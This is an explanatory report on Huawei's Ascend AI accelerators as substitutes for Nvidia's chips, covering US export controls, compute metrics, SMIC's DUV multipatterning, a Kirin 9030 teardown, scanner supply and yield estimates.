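# Huawei's Ascend AI chips, made without EUV lithography, as a substitute for Nvidia's

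## The chips, the restrictions and what counts as a substitute

The Chinese technology company Huawei designs the Ascend family of AI accelerators, which are processors for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. The American company Nvidia dominates the world market for AI accelerators. US export rules restrict Nvidia's sales of its best accelerators to China, and other restrictions keep out the machines a Chinese factory would need to make chips of the same kind. Ascend is China's main replacement for Nvidia's chips. How well it replaces them depends partly on the hardware and partly on what one chooses to compare.

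### What an accelerator consists of

The word "chip" can mean either a die or a package. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, the round disc on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit at once. A package is the finished device, which may hold several dies.

An accelerator's package contains at least one logic die, which does the arithmetic, and several stacks of memory. The memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of vertically stacked dies of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers. The stacks sit right beside the logic die on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring carries thousands of signals in parallel. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, puts the largest possible logic die at about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more silicon place several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation,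 for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

The number of transistors that fit on a die depends on the process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, but the names don't match any measured length, so transistor density is more useful for comparing them. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre with its newest process in mass production, according to Epoch AI. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin generation.

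Much of that difference comes from the light used in lithography, the process that projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use one of 13.5, which allows finer lines to be printed in a single exposure. A factory without EUV can still make fine lines by multipatterning, which builds up one layer of the chip through several exposures, depositions or etches. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judge in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that one of the older DUV scanners from the Dutch manufacturer ASML can make 7-nanometre-class logic perfectly well.

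### The restrictions

Huawei lost access to its foundry, TSMC, before China lost access to Nvidia's high-end chips. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for chips made to Huawei's designs with American equipment, anywhere in the world, and TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei that September. Huawei later obtained TSMC dies in breach of the controls. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has not allowed ASML, the only company that sells EUV machines, to ship them to China since 2019. The consultancy Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* names the block on EUV machines and the loss of Nvidia's high-end processors as the two constraints that pushed Huawei to rework its whole range of AI hardware.

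US export controls on the accelerators themselves date from 7 October 2022. The rule of that date covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export-control agency, justified the rule on the grounds that China was using advanced computing, including AI, to modernise its military (Federal Register, 2022).

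The 2022 rule restricted an accelerator only if it combined a high arithmetic rate with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links. On 17 October 2023 the agency dropped the link-speed criterion. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials now consider a chip's total performance, its performance density (performance divided by die area), and whether the seller designed or marketed it for data centres. The density criterion is meant to stop buyers from matching the power of one restricted chip with a larger number of small ones, a workaround that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes.

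On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on more chipmaking equipment, and on certain goods from outside the United States that would help China make advanced chips. Companies had until 31 December to comply with most of these controls, according to the agency's notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). Those four weeks considerably affected how many Ascend chips Huawei could finish afterwards.

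### The Ascend family

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, when it could still order chips from TSMC. It designed the 910B for SMIC's N+2, a 7-nanometre-class process that uses DUV machines. The 910C puts two 910B dies in one package and entered mass production in the first quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The 910B and 910C can also use dies from TSMC, so a given unit may not have been made on the process Huawei designed the chip for.

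The 950 series moves to SMIC's next process, N+3. It comes in two versions with the same compute die but different memory, because language models run in two stages with different needs. The system first reads the prompt (prefill), which depends mostly on arithmetic, then writes the answer piece by piece (decode), which depends mostly on how fast memory can deliver data. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) assigned the 950PR to prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT to decode and training, which presumably explains the letters.

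| Chip | Timing | Process | Logic dies per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | Launched 2019 | TSMC, 7 nm class | 1 |
| 910B | Most of 2024's shipments | SMIC N+2 | 1 |
| 910C | Mass production from early 2025 | SMIC N+2 | 2 |
| 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 2 |
| 950DT | Planned for fourth quarter of 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 2 |
| 960DT | Announced for first quarter of 2027 | SMIC N+3 | Not announced |
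| 960PR | Announced for third quarter of 2027 | SMIC N+3 | Not announced |

Xu's 2025 roadmap scheduled a single Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, announced new launch dates for the 960DT and 960PR. Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) puts the 960DT three quarters ahead of the earlier plan and the 960PR one quarter ahead. Both dates are still plans, and they don't indicate how many chips Huawei will produce.

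Huawei does not expect to catch up in chip manufacturing soon. Xu repeated in 2025 that the Chinese mainland would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time". The 960 is meant to double the computing power of the 950, but Epoch AI expects both to use N+3. If so, most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more of them per package.

### Counting dies and packages

Huawei's engineers call an accelerator an NPU (neural processing unit), but they use the term in two senses. This causes the most confusion with the CloudMatrix384, Huawei's best-known supernode. A supernode, which Huawei markets as a SuperPoD, is a group of accelerators on a network fast enough for them to work closely together. The CloudMatrix384 has 48 servers and 384 Ascend 910C chips, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

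*StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also counts each two-die package as one NPU, which gives 384 NPUs, eight to a server. *INDEXSERVE* (2026) describes the same machine as having 768 NPUs, sixteen to a server. Both papers have authors at Huawei and Peking University, so affiliation doesn't show which convention a paper uses. The memory per NPU does, because one die of a 910C has 64 GB and the whole package has 128 GB. A speed "per NPU" in *INDEXSERVE* is therefore for one die, or half a 910C package.

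Totals also differ by a factor of two depending on whether packages or dies are counted. Caijing reports that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 910C supernodes by September 2026. If each has its full 384 packages, that makes at least 384,000 packages, or 768,000 "NPUs" if each die is counted separately.

Nvidia has also counted its chips in two ways. It announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages. Xu used the older name in 2025 when he said that Huawei's coming Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's system. He was comparing Huawei's packages with Nvidia's dies. The ratio is about 114 if packages are counted for both, so his mistake understated Huawei's lead in processor count. But having more processors is an advantage only if each does a comparable amount of work.

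### Two measures of computing power

Adding up unlike chips takes a common unit. The American rules use total processing power (their own term is total processing performance, or TPP). It is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = rate × bit length

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, reaches 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 on 8-bit numbers, which both give a TPP of about 15,800. Huawei rates the Ascend 950 at 1,000 TFLOPS on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 8,000 in both cases.

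The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia's older A100 is just above it at 4,992, which is its 312 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers multiplied by 16. The original Ascend 910 would be below it at 4,096, based on the 256 TFLOPS reported in *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on programming that chip. Chips with a lower TPP are also controlled if their performance density is high enough. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, gives the thresholds as a TPP of 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

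Estimates of national output mostly use the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak rate divided by that of one H100. Epoch AI uses 8-bit rates where it can. For the Ascend 950, the ratio is 1,000 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.51. The 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares it at 16 bits. Xu gives 300,000 TFLOPS for a supernode of 384 packages, or about 781 TFLOPS per package, which is 0.79 of an H100's 16-bit rate.

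The newer 950 scores lower than the older 910C on this measure. Each package still has two logic dies, but Huawei shrank them from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably because smaller dies are easier to make without defects. A finer manufacturing process did not make up for the lost area. However, the 950 supports 8-bit and 4-bit formats that the 910C lacks, and whether that outweighs its lower score depends on the workload.

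Both measures leave out memory, a serious omission for Ascend. The 950PR and the 950DT each count as 0.51 of an H100, but the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT's delivers 4, compared with 3.35 for the H100. *SGEMM-cube* divides a chip's arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth. The same calculation shows that an H100 working on 16-bit numbers must perform about 295 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Decode usually involves far fewer operations per byte, so the units wait for data and a higher peak rate would not help. For that kind of work, a 950DT may be worth more than half an H100 and considerably more than a 950PR.

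The result also depends on the number format. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 reaches 13,500 TFLOPS, 6.75 times the 950's 2,000. An H100-equivalent calculated at 8 bits does not reflect that 4-bit speed. Neither measure accounts for electricity, price, the network between chips or the software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower than its score suggests, because CANN, Huawei's software layer for programming Ascend, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

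### Three tests of substitution

Someone who calls Ascend a substitute for Nvidia's chips may be making any of three claims, and they call for different evidence.

One claim is that a single Ascend package can do the work of a single Nvidia package. Whether it can depends heavily on which Nvidia chip it is compared with. The 950 does arithmetic at roughly half the rate of an H100, but the H100 is two generations old, and the 950's peak rate at 4 bits is about a seventh of a B300's. Comparing single chips matters most to buyers who are short of space or power. It also shows most directly how much performance Huawei loses without EUV.

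A different claim concerns whole systems on a given task, such as training a particular model or serving it at a particular speed. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A CloudMatrix384 has 384 packages where Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 72, and Xu promised that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin system. That figure compares peak rates, though, and the Huawei system fills 160 cabinets. A proper test would compare the output, electricity use and cost of both systems on the same task. Even if Huawei clearly won, it would use more chips. If one CloudMatrix384 is needed to match one NVL72, Huawei needs more than five times as many packages to do the same work.

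That is why Ascend can do badly on the remaining test, national output, even if it does well on the other two. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By that measure, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. This comparison understates China's position, because China would have bought only part of Nvidia's worldwide supply and other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, add to the domestic total. But it also overstates what Huawei could make without foreign memory. By the same estimate, only about 240,000 of the Ascends carry Chinese-made HBM, about 750,000 use a slower memory that Chinese factories could supply, and the remaining half a million or so depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

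## Printing 7-nanometre features without EUV lithography

Huawei's shortfall in both speed and numbers starts with how its chips are made. SMIC prints Ascend dies with light of 193 nanometres, yet the finest wires on its newest process are less than 25 nanometres wide. TSMC used the same type of DUV machine when it began commercial 7-nanometre production in 2018, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The Chip Collective's *How To Write Small and Do Other Things Small Part 2* notes that Intel's 10-nanometre process also did without EUV, spacing its tightest wires 36 nanometres apart. Both companies then adopted EUV for newer processes. SMIC can't, so it has to push DUV further than they did.

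### The limit of a single exposure

Engineers describe the fineness of a pattern by its pitch, which is the width of one line plus the gap beside it. The half-pitch is half of that. The smallest half-pitch a scanner can print in one exposure is:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. In an immersion scanner, a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises it to 1.35, whereas in air it can't exceed 1. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the angle of the illumination, the mask and the photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on the wafer). Good engineering lowers k1, but physics sets a floor of 0.25 for a single exposure of regular lines. A factory that achieves 0.28 gets:

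0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

The pitch is therefore about 80 nanometres. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* gives the same limit.

Standard EUV machines have a smaller aperture, 0.33, but their shorter wavelength of 13.5 nanometres more than compensates. With the same k1, the smallest half-pitch is about 11.5 nanometres, or a pitch of 23. In practice, factories don't print lines that close together. According to SemiWiki, a trade site for chip engineers, random variation in the exposure starts to spoil the lines at half-pitches below about 17 nanometres, and even EUV users turn to double exposures.

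### Building one layer in several steps

The most direct way to print lines at a pitch below 80 nanometres is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). The factory prints half of the lines, etches them, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist and prints the other half in the gaps. In theory this halves the pitch. But the second exposure has to land exactly between the lines of the first, and any error makes one gap too wide and its neighbour too narrow. Semiconductor Engineering puts the reduction in pitch at 30% and adds that a 7-nanometre process may need a third round of printing and etching.

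Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) gets two lines out of every printed one without a second exposure:

1. Print lines at a pitch the scanner can manage and etch them into a temporary material. These lines are the mandrels.
2. Deposit a thin film over everything, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. Etch straight down, so that the film disappears from the flat surfaces and stays on the side walls.
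4. Remove the mandrels. Each leaves behind two thin walls, called spacers, which serve as the pattern for the layer below.

The thickness of the film now sets the position of the lines, and factories can control thickness more tightly than they can align two exposures. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the last three steps with the spacers as the new mandrels. In an example from The Chip Collective, doubling the lines reduces an 82-nanometre pitch to 41 nanometres, and quadrupling them reduces it to about 21.

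Spacers produce only long parallel lines, but a circuit needs wires that stop and start, so the factory has to cut the lines with further exposures, each with its own mask. Michael Lercel of ASML says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* that double patterning reaches a pitch of 38 nanometres only for plain lines, and that anything else takes more exposures than the theoretical number.

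Cuts are hard to place because a misplaced one can sever the neighbouring wire. One remedy is to alternate lines of two materials, so that an etch that removes one leaves the other intact. Each material then needs its own cuts. *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*, by the lithography blogger chentfred, describes a scheme that uses one mask for a grid of possible cut positions, plus one EUV mask or two DUV masks for each material to select the actual cuts. With DUV alone, such a layer would take five masks for the cuts and one for the lines.

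### Why 32.5 nanometres needs quadruple patterning

The wires on a chip lie in layers, numbered upwards from the transistors. The lowest, M0, connects transistors within a cell, the small block of circuitry that designers repeat across the die. On SMIC's N+3 process, M0 has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. To make it by double patterning, the scanner would have to print mandrels at 65 nanometres. Rearranging the formula gives the k1 that each of N+3's tightest layers would need:

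| Layer of N+3 | Pitch | Mandrel pitch for double patterning | k1 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins (transistor channels) | about 32 nm | 64 nm | 0.22 |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | 65 nm | 0.23 |
| M1 | 38 nm | 76 nm | 0.27 |
| M2 | 40 nm | 80 nm | 0.28 |

Double patterning is just possible for M1 and M2. For the fins and M0, it would require a k1 below the physical limit of 0.25, so no immersion scanner could print the mandrels. With quadruple patterning, the M0 mandrels can be 130 nanometres apart, which is easy to expose, and the difficulty is then in deposition and etching.

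### Where the costs arise

Each added exposure requires another mask, scanner pass, and round of coating, baking and developing. Each round of spacers adds a deposition and several etches. *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* reports that the critical metal layers of a 7-nanometre process take three immersion exposures, compared with one EUV exposure. The Chip Collective counts one or two lithography steps, one deposition and one etch for an EUV layer. By contrast, SemiWiki cites Chinese research from 2023 that considered six masks for a single layer of a 5-nanometre process.

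Scanner time matters more to SMIC than to a company that can order more scanners. If a layer takes three exposures instead of one, the same scanners can finish only a third as many of those layers in a day. Wafers also spend longer in the factory, which delays deliveries and makes engineers wait longer to see whether a process change worked.

Misalignment reduces performance as well as the number of working dies. Designers have to allow for the worst case, in which two wires end up closer together than planned. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi patterning problems grow*, that allowance causes excessive capacitance in 7-nanometre wiring, which slows signals. In the same article, David Fried of the software company Coventor says the wires in one small region can come from 15 different masks, each with its own variation.

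Whether multipatterning costs more per wafer is less clear. SemiWiki argues from cost estimates presented at a 2021 EUV workshop that two immersion exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure and use half as much energy, and that four are cheaper than two EUV exposures. An older blog post by Siemens, which sells chip-design software, also judged multipatterning more cost-effective than the EUV machines of its day, though it cited estimates by the toolmaker Tokyo Electron that multipatterned wafers cost significantly more than single-exposure ones. *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches* (2018) found that immersion and EUV methods of making very fine lines cost about the same if every wafer came out perfect, but favoured EUV because it loses less to defects and takes less time. Defects and slower production probably handicap SMIC, too, more than the price of each processing step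 does.

There is little good evidence on how much SMIC's wafers cost compared with TSMC's. The usual figure is that SMIC's 5-nanometre wafers would cost up to 50% more. Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm development completed in 2025* took it from data by the Korean brokerage Kiwoom Securities that a tipster had spotted. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeated it from Wccftech, so the two articles are one piece of evidence. The figure was also a forecast for a process SMIC hadn't finished, and it can't be applied directly to N+2 or N+3.

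### The Kirin 9030 teardown

The evidence on what SMIC can print is far better. The company's first 7-nanometre-class process appeared in the MinerVa, a Bitcoin-mining chip. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* found that the chip resembled TSMC's 7-nanometre work. The title is overstated, since SMIC's scanners are Dutch. SMIC's N+2 process followed in Huawei's phones in 2023, and its N+3 process now ships in the Kirin 9030, also a phone processor.

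SemiAnalysis took the Kirin 9030 apart at its laboratory in Oregon. The team cut thin slices through the processor cores and on-chip memory in two perpendicular directions and measured them under a transmission electron microscope (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). For comparison, they did the same with MediaTek's Helio G99, a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, which is also a refinement of a 7-nanometre process but uses some EUV. Most of the N+2 values below are derived from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report.

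| Dimension (nm) | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| M0 pitch | 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |
| M1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch | 42 | 40 | about 40 |

The microscope can distinguish double from quadruple patterning, though it can't show which wavelength printed a line. Small errors in spacer thickness make line widths vary in a repeating sequence. The sequence repeats every two lines in wiring layers M1 and M2, as double patterning would produce, and every four lines in M0, as quadruple patterning would. None of the wiring layers on N6 needs quadruple patterning.

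Ahmad and Wagner calculate a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. Both figures are standard weighted averages, with 60% of the weight on a simple logic gate and 40% on a flip-flop, a larger storage circuit. SMIC has slightly exceeded the density of a TSMC process that had EUV available. Part of the gain comes from layout. For example, N+3 shortens the cell by placing the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, rather than off to the side as in N6.

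N6 is an old process, though. N+3 has about half the density of TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia's Rubin uses, and Ahmad and Wagner put its density 38% below that of the densest cells in Intel's 18A. N+3 does have a tighter M0 metal pitch than the 36 nanometres in Intel's latest laptop chips, which use 18A. Intel can use the wider spacing because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, leaving the front wiring free for signals. Minimum metal pitch is therefore a poor way to rank processes, as Ahmad and Wagner say of their own headline, which relies on it.

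The efficiency gap is much wider than the density gap. The Kirin's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's current low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, or more than five times the work per watt. Even the fast core of Apple's M1, from 2020, is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the difference partly to the manufacturing process and partly to Huawei's core designs, but the measurements don't separate the two.

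### From a phone chip to an accelerator

The Ascend 950 also uses N+3, so it should have the same pitches, patterning and maximum density. The Kirin also contains three small AI cores from the Ascend family. The teardown is therefore good evidence that SMIC can make the transistors an Ascend 950 needs, and of their approximate density.

It is much weaker evidence of how well the finished accelerator works. The more-than-fivefold gap in efficiency is between general-purpose processor cores, whereas an accelerator uses most of its power for arithmetic and for moving data to and from memory. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of logic cell in the Kirin, a compact one with two fins per transistor, but Huawei might want a faster type for a data-centre chip. The upper wiring layers also vary between designs, even on the same process.

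Defects also spoil a larger share of big dies, and the Kirin, at about 140 square millimetres, is only about a third the size of a 950 compute die. The sale of Kirin phones proves that SMIC can make enough small dies to be worth selling at Huawei's prices, but it is weak evidence of what large dies cost.

### The scanners China has and can still buy

Every advanced chip that China makes, including those on the N+3 process, relies on ASML machines already installed there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*.

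ASML's freedom to sell immersion scanners to China depends on the model and the customer. The Dutch government has restricted sales of the three best models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, to the whole of China since late 2023, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP that argues for tighter controls. In January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch had partly withdrawn a licence for the 2050i and 2100i (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). American rules required licences for the older NXT:1970i and 1980i only at certain advanced factories, such as SMIC's 7-nanometre lines. Since September 2024 ASML has had to apply for those licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

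The 1980i is good enough for 7-nanometre chips, so the rule works only if the machines stay in the factories that ordered them. The House committee found that Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. ASML sold 26% of its immersion scanners to China in 2022 and 70% in 2024.

Estimates of the number of DUV machines in China vary with the period they cover. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 imported from 2021 to 2024. *Lithography War* (lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, estimates that 350 immersion scanners now operate in China. Many of them make memory or older types of chip, so far fewer are available for Ascend dies.

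DUV scanners need spare parts and regular servicing. The MATCH Act, a US bill that had not become law by late November 2026, would restrict more DUV sales and the servicing of scanners already in China. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match the American rules. The Dutch foreign ministry calls this extraterritorial reach "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Chinese factories have prepared by hiring third-party engineers and buying grey-market parts, according to Tom's Hardware. lithos_graphein, who opposes the bill, thinks a service ban would backfire because Chinese toolmakers could take over the machines, dismantle them and study the data they generate.

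### China's own immersion scanner

In July 2026 a source told Reuters that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass-producing immersion scanners, but that the machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) carries this report and an earlier one from The Information, which put output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC among the first customers. Analysts at JPMorgan cautioned that producing a handful of scanners is far from producing tools that reliably print thousands of wafers.

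Even if Aishengna meets its plan for both years, its 25 machines will equal only about 7% of the fleet that lithos_graphein describes. ASML expects to ship 130 immersion systems in 2026 alone, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), and some critical parts of the Chinese machine still come from Japan.

In June, the AI Futures Project predicted that Chinese scanners good enough for 7-nanometre chips would reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. This is a harder milestone than the one China has now reached, but ChinaTechNews.com treats them as the same and presents the news as an embarrassment for the project. The project made its prediction in two ways. The world industry needed 27 to 30 years to get from early DUV machines to TSMC's 7-nanometre production, and adding that to the dates of comparable Chinese milestones gave 2032 to 2038. The project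 also matched a Chinese prototype from 2025 with ASML's machines of 2007 and added the 8 to 11 years ASML then needed, which gave 2033 to 2036. It also mentioned a Chinese plan for mass production as early as 2027, with a machine similar to one that ASML introduced in 2009. Aishengna has started perhaps a year ahead of that plan.

Other forecasters disagree in both directions. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that the bank expects Chinese immersion scanners in high-volume manufacturing within two to five years. lithos_graphein thinks even 2030 is too early. He cites Nikon, which still can't get its immersion scanners into advanced factories, although he considers them as good as ASML's. Nikon's difficulty is a weaker guide to China than he suggests, because Nikon's customers could always buy from ASML instead, and SMIC may not be able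 to. Still, chipmakers have to test a new scanner on real wafers for months or years before relying on it, and until then any growth in 7-nanometre output will come mainly from ASML machines.

### How far N+4 and N+5 can go

Ahmad and Wagner also work out what SMIC could do next with DUV alone. Their N+4 is a projection, with a gate pitch of 54 nanometres and a cell height of 198. Density rises as the area of the cell shrinks, so:

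113.4 × (57 × 228) / (54 × 198) ≈ 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre

That is about the density of TSMC's N5. To reach it, SMIC would have to reduce the M2 pitch to about 35 nanometres. Double patterning at that pitch would need a k1 of 0.245, just below the physical minimum, so M2, like M0, would need quadruple patterning. M1 probably would too, unless SMIC accepted fewer wires on that layer. Ahmad and Wagner think each change looks feasible, but they expect the whole step to be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3 and to leave less margin for error.

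Ahmad and Wagner assume that for N+5, SMIC moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done. The cell could then shrink to a height of 170 nanometres with a gate pitch of 53 nanometres, for a density of 163.6 million. Some of the wiring on the front could also become slightly coarser and easier to print. But SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers and align patterns on both sides. They don't expect the result to compete with leading processes on cost, and they see little to gain from further shrinking beyond N+5. Huawei's plans for denser chips after that rely on stacking layers of logic.

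Epoch AI thinks the first Ascend on N+4 will probably be the 970, due in late 2028. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips in 2020, so SMIC would reach that density in an accelerator about eight years later. TSMC aims to be producing its 1.6-nanometre-class A16 by 2028. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

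## Yield and the number of working dies per wafer

SMIC has to process a whole wafer regardless of how many of its dies work. The die yield, the share of dies that work, is lower for a large Ascend die than for a Kirin phone chip made on the same process, and the extra steps of multipatterning reduce it further.

### The Poisson model

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal flaws land on the wafer at random. If there are D flaws per square centimetre on average and a die has an area of A square centimetres, the average die catches A × D flaws. Some dies catch several and others none. The Poisson distribution gives the share with none:

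Y = exp(−A × D)

Under this model, doubling a die's area squares the yield, so if half of the dies work at one size, a quarter work at twice that size.

Epoch AI applies the idea to the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor made on N+2, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. That implies a defect density of:

D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 ≈ 0.26 per cm²

The same density gives these yields for the dies in the two Ascends:

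- 910C, 665 mm²: exp(−6.65 × 0.26) ≈ 18%
- 950, 400 mm²: exp(−4.00 × 0.26) ≈ 35%

The 70% is an illustration and not a measurement, and the model is crude. It assumes that flaws land independently, that their density is the same everywhere and that any one of them kills a die. Real flaws tend to cluster, which helps large dies, because many of the flaws then land on dies that are already dead. The negative binomial model allows for this:

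Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

A lower α means that defects cluster more. With α at 3, a commonly used value, a 70% yield for a phone die implies a 24% yield for the 910C's die, instead of the 18% implied if defects don't cluster.

Some failures have little to do with random defects. A misaligned exposure can ruin every die on a wafer, whatever their size, and a die with no defects may still run too slowly. The 0.26 figure also comes from a chip made on N+2, while the Ascend 950 uses N+3, which may well be worse.

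### From wafers to packages

A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm². Dividing that by the area of a die gives too high a count, because rectangular dies don't fit neatly into a circle. A common approximation subtracts the loss at the edge, where d is the diameter of the wafer:

gross dies = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

With A in square millimetres, this gives about 80 dies for the 910C and 143 for the 950. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley uses 78 for the 910B, which has the same die as the 910C.

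In early 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of close to 40% for the 910C. If that is a die yield, the defect density is about 0.14 per cm², and the results look very different:

| Defects per cm² | Chip | Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Two-die packages per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 910C | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| 0.26 | 950 | 35% | 50 | 25 |
| 0.14 | 910C | 40% | 32 | 16 |
| 0.14 | 950 | 58% | 82 | 41 |

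Cutting the defect density by almost half would more than double the output of 910Cs, but would raise the yield of the phone die only from 70% to 83%. A small error in estimating SMIC's defect density therefore causes a large error in estimating Ascend production.

Some packages also fail during assembly. Industry sources told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that about 75% of 910Cs pass, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. At that rate, 5 of the 7 packages in the first row would work, as would 12 of the 16 in the third row. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80%.

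### The published estimates

The available figures come from anonymous sources and outside analysts. In November 2024 Reuters reported a yield of about 20% for the 910C, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024). Three months later the Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported a yield of nearly 40%, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, add that the Ascend line was making money for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield.

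The two reports are hard to reconcile. The Financial Times dated the 20% to about a year earlier, whereas Reuters's figure would mean the yield doubled in three months. In March 2025, CSIS contradicted the higher figure, citing sources who put SMIC's yield for advanced chips at about 20% and blamed a lack of equipment, according to Fortune (2025).

Mizuho and Morgan Stanley both gave yield estimates of 30%. Mizuho's was for SMIC in general, in a note about Nvidia that Wccftech quotes, but TechNode (2025) repeated it as the yield of the 910C. Morgan Stanley's was for the 910B in 2025, and the bank expected 70% by 2027. For a 665 mm² die, that improvement would require a 70% cut in defect density in two years. Zafar's article on the forecast relies on a snippet of the bank's report that someone posted on social media, so it doesn't include the bank's assumptions.

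Patel and colleagues call their yield assumptions conservative. They assume lower yields than those of TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and expect SMIC's yields to improve as its processes mature. 3DTested, a hardware site, interprets their assumption as a yield below 50%. Patel and colleagues also claim that 20,000 wafers a month could supply millions of Ascend dies a month. This is too optimistic at any yield, because that many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies, including the ones that fail. 3DTested gives the output as several million chips a year, which is much more plausible.

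Bloomberg reported that Cambricon, Huawei's domestic rival, had a yield of roughly 20% on its largest N+2 dies. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* contrasts this with more than 60% in test runs of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The comparison means little without the die sizes.

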